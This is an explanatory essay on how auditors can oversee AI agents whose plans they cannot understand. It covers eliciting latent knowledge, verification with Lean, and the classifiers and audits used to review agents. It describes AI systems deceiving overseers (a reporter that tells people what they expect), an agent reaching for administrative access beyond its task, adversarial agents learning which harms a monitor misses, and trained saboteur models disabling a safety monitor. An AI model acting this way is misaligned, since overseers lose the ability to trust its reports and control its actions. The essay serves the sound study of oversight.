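| Check the predicted consequence | Ignore the reasoning and ask whether the water will stay safe to drink | Whether the prediction is honest |
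| Trust the explainer | Approve the schedule because the last 50 worked | Whether this one is like the last 50 |

Researchers have tried the first response in board games and the second in mathematics, where it is fairly easy to tell whether they worked. The evidence on the third is mostly theoretical.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

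They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and settling on the best one. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared that continuation with worse ones from the same search, and looked for a v that satisfied this condition:

```
v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   for every step t
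```

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity t moves into the chosen continuation, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in a worse one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The total is a score for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers preferred lists with most entries at zero, so that each captured little beyond one idea. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because those positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

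Most of the concepts the researchers found were useless for teaching. To filter them, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

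The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. A concept counted as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human ones. This test removed 27.1% of these concepts, leaving about one in 57 of the original set. The test is indirect, since some players may understand an idea that is rare in human games.

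The four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
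| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the players gave 13 right answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 out of 52 afterwards. Every player improved, but the final puzzles may have been easier than the first, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

The grandmasters' comments give some idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, a player made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the squares around the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. Provoking a pawn advance is an old idea, but giving up the queen for a long-term advantage breaks a rule beginners learn. This player solved none of four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

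The grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved using extra space on the board instead of winning back lost material. Before the teaching, he found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept, though he missed some of the reasons for it. Afterwards, he failed a puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero weigh familiar considerations differently. For example, human players tend to bring the king to safety early, but AlphaZero does not.

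### Why chess is a favourable case

Chess has clear results, so everyone already knew that AlphaZero's advice was good. AlphaZero also showed the moves it rated best, and nobody had trained it to mislead its pupils. An untrusted explainer could choose examples that make a harmful pattern look beneficial. The four pupils were also exceptional players, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, a level few players ever reach.

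The grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's choices from examples, so they never had to judge an explanation in words. Engineers who learned to predict the valve agent's schedules in the same way would know what it was likely to do next, but not whether it was damaging the pipes. To find that out, they would also have to study what happened to the pipes.

Explaining a machine's ideas in words has proved difficult. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored explanations of chess moves by how well the ideas they named carried over to new positions. The best language models did surprisingly poorly, because they often described surface features of the board. BinProp, a method that looks for properties that appear after one move but not after the alternative, nearly tripled the models' average score. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

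An auditor could score explanations the same way. If the explanation is that the valve schedule works by keeping two pressure waves apart, the engineers can use that idea to predict which of ten new schedules will leak least, then simulate all ten. If the idea doesn't help them choose, they have only learned a description of one schedule, not a concept.

Even a concept that passes may hold only in familiar conditions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a different chess program, which has an Elo rating of 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Part of its strength seems to come from familiarity with ordinary positions. Schut and colleagues tested only standard chess, so nobody knows how well the grandmasters' new ideas would apply outside it.

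Go offers evidence on a larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that since superhuman programs appeared, human players had improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. But the players had years to learn and could try out each idea in games that harmed nobody, while the water engineers have to decide before tonight.

### Checking without understanding

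A person can sometimes verify a claim without having the concept behind it. For example, a colour-blind auditor might hold two pens that look identical to her, while the explainer says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the pens were identical, the explainer could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the pens differ, although she still doesn't know what red looks like.

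This is an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a more powerful prover that she doesn't trust. She picks her questions at random so that a liar can't prepare for them. Computer scientists have proved that questioning a single prover this way can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same large class that two ideal debaters can settle before a judge.

The theorem has a limitation when a problem involves a black box, which both sides can query but neither can open. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites Fortnow and Sipser's result that, for some black boxes, questioning one prover cannot verify every true claim that no input has a certain property. A clearance is a claim of this kind, namely that no input does harm. People often know pipes, markets and human bodies only by observing how they respond, though these are not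 black boxes in the strict mathematical sense. The comparison suggests that clearing an action in the physical world may be harder than clearing a program whose code everyone can read.

### Proofs that came before understanding

Mathematicians have a more practical way to check what they don't understand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Writing such proofs used to take a lot of work. People spent about 20 working years on 500,000 lines for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

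In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 working years to read it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians will take years to work out the ideas for themselves, and that they won't be satisfied until they have. On the day of the announcement, he nevertheless bet that the proof would stand (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

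A checked proof can look strange even to a specialist. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the central construction "alien". The claims she needed were so scattered through OpenAI's paper that she asked another AI model to collect them. At that point the proof checker Lean had accepted the proof, but apparently no human had understood it.

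Understanding followed quickly in the case of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. Proving it required showing that a certain kind of formula with many on-off switches always has at least one switch that considerably affects its value. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted the proof.

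Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan then worked through the argument and wrote a shorter account for experts. They were well prepared because they had settled a special case in August. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but believed it because Lean had checked it and other people had understood it.

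Like the grandmasters, these four researchers learned the machine's ideas, but they had the advantage that Lean had already verified the argument. An auditor would also benefit from having the result verified before trying to understand the ideas behind it. If a program has verified that the valve schedule keeps every pipe below its pressure limit, the pipes' safety tonight doesn't depend on whether the engineers understand the underlying pattern, and they can study it later.

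A checker is only useful against an untrusted explainer if the explainer can't exploit its flaws. Lean has had bugs that allowed false proofs, including a proof that 0 equals 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. He sees no sign that this is happening. By 20 November, people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but nobody had needed to retract one that had a Lean proof.

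### Somebody has to state the harm

A program can check only the statement somebody gives it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily people get a statement wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious Lean version, written for natural numbers, is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

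That error would do little damage, since Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. But a mistake can also make a safety requirement too weak, as with the session property that left out the units. Similarly, a proof that the *average* pressure in each pipe stays below the limit could be correct while brief surges burst the pipes. A requirement that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the mistake.

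The statement can also be too long for anyone to check. A company called Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. Xena reports encountering nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully, and argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This reasoning works for a theorem that mathematicians already believed, because a misstated version would probably be false and therefore impossible to prove. It doesn't work for a safety requirement, because a proof could still succeed if the requirement were too weak.

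A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is right. Xena points out that of the 290 mathematics papers OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two arguments don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the statement it contains, but nobody has checked the written argument, and a reader may rely on it in the belief that a computer has. An auditor should therefore ask exactly which statement the program verified and treat the explainer's commentary as separate.

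For the valve schedule, it is easy to state formally that no pipe exceeds six bars of pressure. Stating formally that nobody falls ill would require a description of pipe linings, bacteria, human bodies and the habits of everyone who drinks the water, and a proof would apply only as far as that description was accurate. Mathematicians can define every term in their theorems, but an auditor first has to decide which harms to include.

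### What the camera shows and what the model knows

If the engineers can't state every harm in advance, they might ask the agent whether its plan will have consequences they would object to. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why the engineers might not get an honest answer. Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge only the predicted footage.

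In one sequence, the AI stops a thief. In another, somebody tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the thief has taken it. People will rate both equally highly if the footage is the same. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show.

Developers could try to get at this information by training another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases where people know what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could emerge:

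- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that as its answer.

Where people understand the situation, these reporters give the same answers, so training doesn't favour either one. But if the people labelling the cases make mistakes, training favours the simulator. For example, if they mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 990.

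Translation may also be hard because the predictor may not divide up the world as people do. A person might think of the diamond as inside the vault, in the thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. Translating is still fairly simple then, since the reporter can locate the points that make up the diamond. But another predictor might represent the scene in a way that contains nothing so easy to match with a diamond. A reporter might then learn to imitate people's beliefs because this is easier than translating.

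In the valve case, the new schedule might slowly wear away the pipes' protective lining. If asked whether the water will stay safe, a direct translator would mention the lining. A human simulator would answer yes, because it would predict that the engineers' monthly samples will look normal.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method with a single plausible failure. Their argument doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The experiments after the July 2026 incident don't settle the question either. Mythos 5 correctly said that its attack would be harmful, but a person who had read the same summary would have said so too. An experiment could distinguish the two reporters only in cases where the model knows something its questioners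 would get wrong.

### Harms that people would recognise

The diamond example also gives reason for hope, because the auditor only needs to know whether the diamond is still there, not how somebody tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues stress that whether the diamond is there is a plain fact about the world. By the same reasoning, people will recognise the harm in a burst pipe or a sick child even if the agent caused it using an idea that no human has.

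Christiano had earlier proposed a standard for overseers, called ascription universality, that builds on this hope. To ascribe a belief to a system is to conclude, from its behaviour or internal workings, that it treats something as true. A system meets the standard if we learn at least as much from its stated beliefs as from any beliefs we could ascribe to it in other ways. Suppose a researcher examines the valve agent's network and concludes that it expects the lining to wear away. The agent and the assistants helping to oversee it fail the standard if they had not already told the engineers this.

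An overseer who met such a standard relative to the agent would not need the agent's concept. The engineers would never have to see the pattern in the pressure waves, as long as their assistants told them everything it implied about the pipes and the water. Informed oversight has the same requirement, that the overseer's estimate of an action be at least as good as the agent's own.

The definition has to be broad to be safe. Somebody could record all of a deceptive system's answers in a table and use the table instead. The table would give the same deceptive answers, but an inspector who looked only inside it would find no hidden beliefs, because it does no hidden reasoning. The definition therefore has to cover whatever produced a system, including its training, which makes it harder to apply. It also describes what an overseer should achieve without giving a method for doing so.

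The claim that people will recognise the harm also needs testing on harms less obvious than a missing diamond, including those that arrive slowly. If the lining takes 15 years to wear through, the engineers will have approved thousands of schedules before the first pipe fails. A developer can't wait that long to find out whether the reporter's answers were right, so the training data will contain few such cases.

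Other harms are spread thinly over many people. Say that 8,000 of a town's residents see a doctor about a stomach illness in a typical year, and the new schedule raises this by 1%, or 80 cases. Chance alone makes the yearly total vary by about 90 (the square root of 8,000), so the company would need roughly ten years of records from before the change and ten from after it to see the increase clearly. The 80 extra patients would recognise the harm to themselves but couldn't connect it with the valves.

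A harm may also be easy to explain in another way. The illnesses could come from a hot summer, and the worn lining from old age. The company could reduce this uncertainty by randomly choosing which districts get the new schedule first, because a hot summer would affect all of them. Comparing the districts would still require enough cases, and it would measure only the harms somebody had thought to count.

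People would object to all of these harms if they knew about them, but they can't notice them without help. They therefore depend on the model to report the harms truthfully, and the human simulator fails in exactly these cases. Consequences are easiest to check when they are quick, large and hard to attribute to anything else. The engineers could check those by simulating the schedule or trying it on one street. For the rest, they need either an honest reporter or enough understanding of the mechanism to predict the harm themselves.

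### Refusing what nobody can explain

The engineers could avoid the problem by rejecting every schedule that the agent can't explain to them. Christiano illustrates the drawback of such a rule with the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that its owners can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them.

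Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, questioned whether the rule would have such a large downside. An overseer could give a low rating to any action whose rationale she didn't understand. This would limit the agent to her own level for a while, but she could raise that level later with the help of better AI assistants. The agent could also explain each action to help her judge it.

Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time the overseer's assistants can explain one of them, a more capable agent will be proposing others that are even harder to explain, so the overseer never catches up. He also doubted that explanations would be enough. An agent may know something only from complicated regularities in its training data, and it may have no short argument for it. The overseer also sometimes needs an explanation of why an action is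 bad, which an agent seeking approval has no reason to offer.

Dai then suggested that the overseer could look at results. If an action has good consequences, she can approve it without knowing why it works. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the agent may know of a harm behind the good result. In the water company's case, even if every schedule carried the same independent risk of visible harm, 50 successes in a row would be compatible with a risk of up to about 6% per schedule, and they would provide almost no evidence about harm that takes 15 years to appear.

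It is also unclear what the rule would forbid. As Christiano pointed out, every action has some consequences that people understand and others they don't. The session change looked understandable to an auditor who thought it was a cleanup. Dai proposed asking how much the overseer would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. The overseer would sometimes miss a bad consequence, but so do people who make their own decisions.

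The comparison holds for accidents but not for deliberate harm. When people choose a plan themselves, nothing is searching for flaws they will overlook. An agent trained to win approval may find such flaws, whether or not it intends to. But Dai noted that people can fall into a similar trap without any AI. Someone who tries many ways of protecting a computer network might stumble on one that stops the alarm from detecting attacks. When the alarm stops going off, he concludes that the method works and uses it more. A rule against unexplained actions would have to apply to some human habits as well.

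Competition makes it even harder to refuse plans that auditors can't understand. If systems that act on such plans turn out to be much more effective, Christiano and colleagues expect strong incentives for somebody to build and use them despite the risks. A trading firm that refuses every strategy it can't follow may lose customers to a firm that accepts some, whereas a water company with a local monopoly can refuse a schedule that would cut its leaks by a fifth and still keep its customers.

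The harm the rule does depends on what people give up while they wait for an explanation. For most code changes it should be small, because an agent can usually reach the same result with ordinary code that somebody can explain. It could be very large for a drug that cures a fatal disease through an unknown mechanism, and patients might reasonably prefer careful trials to waiting.

Refusal can also be temporary. Experts had worked through the Aaronson–Ambainis proof by the time the public heard of it, but Aaronson expects the Riemann proof to take years. Nobody is harmed while mathematicians study it, and Lean has already confirmed that there is something worth understanding. The engineers have no such confirmation for the valve schedule as a whole, but they can keep the old schedule running while they study the new one, though water will leak in the meantime.

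## Deciding, and testing the whole procedure

An auditor can do more than approve or refuse an action. Most decisions come down to one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A test or a record confirms a serious harm | The service accepts a session that expired an hour ago |
| Ask for a simpler version | The auditor can't follow the action, and the agent could probably reach the same goal more plainly | The agent rewrites the whole login system to replace one clock function |
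| Allow with limits | The limits keep any remaining harm small and reversible | The new valve schedule runs on one street for a week |
| Escalate | The harm could be serious, and somebody else has the skill or authority to settle the question | A lawyer reads clause 12 before the email to the supplier goes out |
| Pass | Checks likely to reveal a serious harm found none, and people could undo the action | The agent corrects a spelling mistake on a help page |

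Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies several of these verdicts automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and risky ones before they run. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each command. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that needed read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

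A simpler version should have fewer steps to check. A shorter summary of the same steps would leave as many places for an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people miss small but important errors in long displays. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

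Escalation protects people only if the action is held until a reviewer answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It still took 2.5 hours to stop the run. Reviewers can also fall behind. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged records of agents' work a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take them about two years at that pace, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

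### An illustrative calculation

An accusation deserves more weight when harm is more common. All the rates in this example are invented. Of 10,000 flagged actions, 2% are harmful. The explainer makes a true accusation against 70% of the harmful actions and a false one against 20% of the harmless ones. The auditor either reads each accusation and decides whether to accept it, or accepts only those that a runnable test confirms.

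| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 9,800 |
| Explainer makes an accusation | 140 (70%) | 1,960 (20%) |
| Auditor accepts it after reading | 112 (80%) | 588 (30%) |
| Runnable test confirms it | 126 (90%) | 39 (2%) |

```
                  Accepted accusations that are right   Harm among the remaining actions
After reading     112 / (112 + 588) = 16%               88 / 9,300 = 0.9%
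After a test      126 / (126 + 39)  = 76%               74 / 9,835 = 0.8%
```

The auditor who reads accusations is fairly good at telling true ones from false ones, but five out of six that she accepts are false, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. The test rejects false accusations far more reliably, so most of the accusations it confirms are true.

A 16% chance of harm can still justify blocking an action. Suppose a harmful change takes 200 hours to repair and blocking a harmless one wastes four hours. Allowing the flagged change then leads to 32 hours of repairs on average (16% of 200), while blocking it wastes about 3.4 hours (84% of four).

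The test helps much less with clearances. It lowers the remaining risk only from 0.9% to 0.8%, because the explainer made no accusation against 60 of the 200 harmful actions, so there was nothing to test. Even a perfect test would leave a risk of 0.6%. At 0.8%, an auditor who passed sixty actions a day would let through a harmful one about every other day. If each harmful action would lose her 1,000 hours, she would lose eight hours on average per action passed, which is more than the four she would lose by blocking a harmless one. The lack of an accepted accusation is therefore a poor reason to pass an action that could do serious damage.

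To make clearances more reliable, the explainer has to catch more of the harmful actions. If it flagged 95% of them instead of 70%, the risk after testing would fall to about 0.3%. Letting it check more can help. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer examined drafts that reported nine financial figures, one of which was wrong. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. But there is no complete list of the ways a code change could do harm, so an auditor should at least ask what the explainer checked before it reported finding nothing.

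### When the rates don't stay fixed

The calculation assumes that the explainer catches 70% of harmful actions of any kind. That is reasonable for accidents, but an adversarial actor might learn which harms the explainer recognises and choose others. If the explainer then accused only 10% of harmful actions, the test would confirm 18 true accusations and 39 false ones, so 32% of confirmed accusations would be right. The risk in the remaining actions would be 1.8%, almost as high as before the check, but the auditor would still believe it was 0.8%.

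Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. With the original rates, the explainer and the test together catch 63% of harmful actions. If an agent tried three different harmful actions, and each had an independent 37% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 75% of the time. A confirmed block should therefore make the auditor more suspicious of what the same agent proposes next. The 2% base rate can also change, since an agent might behave well for months before attempting anything harmful.

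Anthropic's results show how much a measured miss rate depends on the cases tested. Its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in one study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of those. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the figure fell to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. An organisation that tests its own procedure should likewise withhold some test cases from the people who improve it, and report results for accidents and deliberate attacks separately.

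### Planting cases in the queue

An organisation can find out how often auditors miss harm by planting test cases. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known results alongside those of real patients. AI companies have tested their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

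Anthropic has published a similar test of people approving individual commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no damage. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

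The human check added very little to the automatic one. The classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers stopped six of them. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study.

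Testing the effect of explanations takes a more elaborate design. The organisation needs harmful and harmless cases, and it should decide at random which auditors see an explanation and whether that explanation is right:

| Planted case | No explanation | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Does the auditor miss the harm? | Does a true accusation lead her to block it? | Does a false clearance lead her to pass it? |
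| Harmless | Does she block it anyway? | Does a true clearance lead her to pass it? | Does a false accusation lead her to block it? |

For each of the six combinations, the organisation should report how often auditors reach the wrong verdict and how long they take. It should also report the share of planted harms that get past the whole procedure, including the monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, so reviewers who read 50 of those would miss any harm the automatic filters hadn't selected, even if they judged every record correctly.

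Auditors' average accuracy can rise even when an explainer makes them much worse at catching its errors. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about assistance for people who check AI output, Bridgers (2024) explained why researchers should separate cases in which the assistant was right from those in which it was wrong. Suppose auditors are right 70% of the time without help, and an explainer is right in 80 cases out of 100. If it raises their accuracy to 90% in those 80 cases but lowers it to 40% in the other 20, their average still rises to 80%.

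The wrong explanations should include persuasive ones. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and the people chose that option 86% of the time.

Some planted harms should be omissions, such as a new login page with no expiry check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models reviewing AI-written clinical notes were worse at noticing omissions than errors, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested fixed this. The paper cites an earlier study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of either the errors or the omissions planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

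The share of harmful cases also matters, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. A test in which half the actions are harmful would therefore probably overstate how well auditors would perform on a queue in which 2% are harmful.

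An organisation could train its auditors on a balanced set of cases and measure them on a realistic one, while watching for a rise in false alarms. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the images that people had to label showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in other images that gave immediate feedback, and people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed such cells than when only 20% did.

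Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted cases probably overstate real detection rates, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted cases also include only harms that somebody thought to plant.

### How many cases are enough

Catching every planted harm in a small test proves less than it seems to. If auditors miss none of n independent cases, the highest miss rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

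```
1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 30 cases this gives 9.5%. Auditors who miss nearly one harm in ten would still catch all 30 about 5% of the time. Similarly, the AI reviewer with nine lookups caught every wrong figure in 25 drafts, but its true miss rate could be as high as 11%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
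| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

These numbers count only harmful cases. To plant 299 of them while keeping harmful actions at 2% of the queue, the organisation would need about 15,000 actions. One auditor reviewing sixty a day would need 250 working days. Ten auditors could finish in five weeks, but the pooled result might hide one who misses far more than the others. Thirty versions of the same time-unit error would also provide much weaker evidence than thirty different harms.

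Comparing two procedures also takes many cases. If explanations reduce the miss rate from 50% to 30%, the organisation needs about 93 harmful cases with explanations and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If explanations reduce the miss rate from 10% to 5%, the organisation needs about 435 of each.

### An audit of known saboteurs

An organisation can also plant whole models. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Anthropic tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two benign models for comparison. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 records of conversations with each model, scored them and wrote a report. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

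He identified all five correctly, and put the probability that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company above 97%. The automated auditor's report and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had detected the others' sabotage in individual conversations and almost always flagged it in its summaries of them. But this evidence was lost when the auditor combined thousands of results, because even the benign models often behaved badly in other ways. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

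This researcher could concentrate on a small selection of suspicious cases, while Anthropic's paid testers faced one request after another as they tried to do something else. An explainer that reports on a long agent run should therefore show the auditor the few worst moments in full, even if its overall summary is reassuring.

The test was easy in several ways. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and all of them sometimes did obvious damage, such as disabling a safety monitor when asked to repair it. Models that made only plausible mistakes, or behaved well when they recognised an audit, would be harder to catch. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three. The experiment also had only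 one human auditor and five models, and tossing a coin for each model would give five right answers about 3% of the time.

### When to show help

Google DeepMind has measured when AI assistance improves or worsens people's verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

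The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy.

| Help shown | People's accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
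| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |

The combined procedure was right 91.3% of the time when people had this form of help on the difficult sentences. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

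The benefit didn't last. In a later round, the accuracy of people who worked without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. An organisation would have to keep testing its explainer as its auditors gained experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, had less encouraging results. Dividing the work by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was little use for deciding when to ask a person. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of that gain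 came from people accepting correct suggestions, and they did not become significantly better at rejecting wrong ones. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped with some tasks but made no difference on three tests of detecting deception.

For the session change, these results favour showing the auditor the two time units and the result for the expired session before any verdict from the explainer. Unless planted cases have shown that the explainer is more confident when it is right, its confidence should not be used to choose which changes she sees. An untrusted explainer could also report false confidence to keep a change away from her.

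### Questioning the people responsible

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would measure whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it, rather than whether people catch a planted flaw. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software and question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI had done. The meeting would take place at short notice and last about ninety minutes. Participants could use AI tools to find and display material, but they would have to answer the questions themselves.

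The depth of understanding they need depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subject |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully explain |

Someone on the team must be able to answer each important question, but no single person has to know everything. In a fictional example, a team builds a system that automatically promotes the best version of a model. The team leader describes the design well and says the system leaves incomplete test runs out of its ranking. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that it instead fills in missing scores with the median of the other scores. The team fails because an incomplete run could have won and nobody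 knows whether one has.

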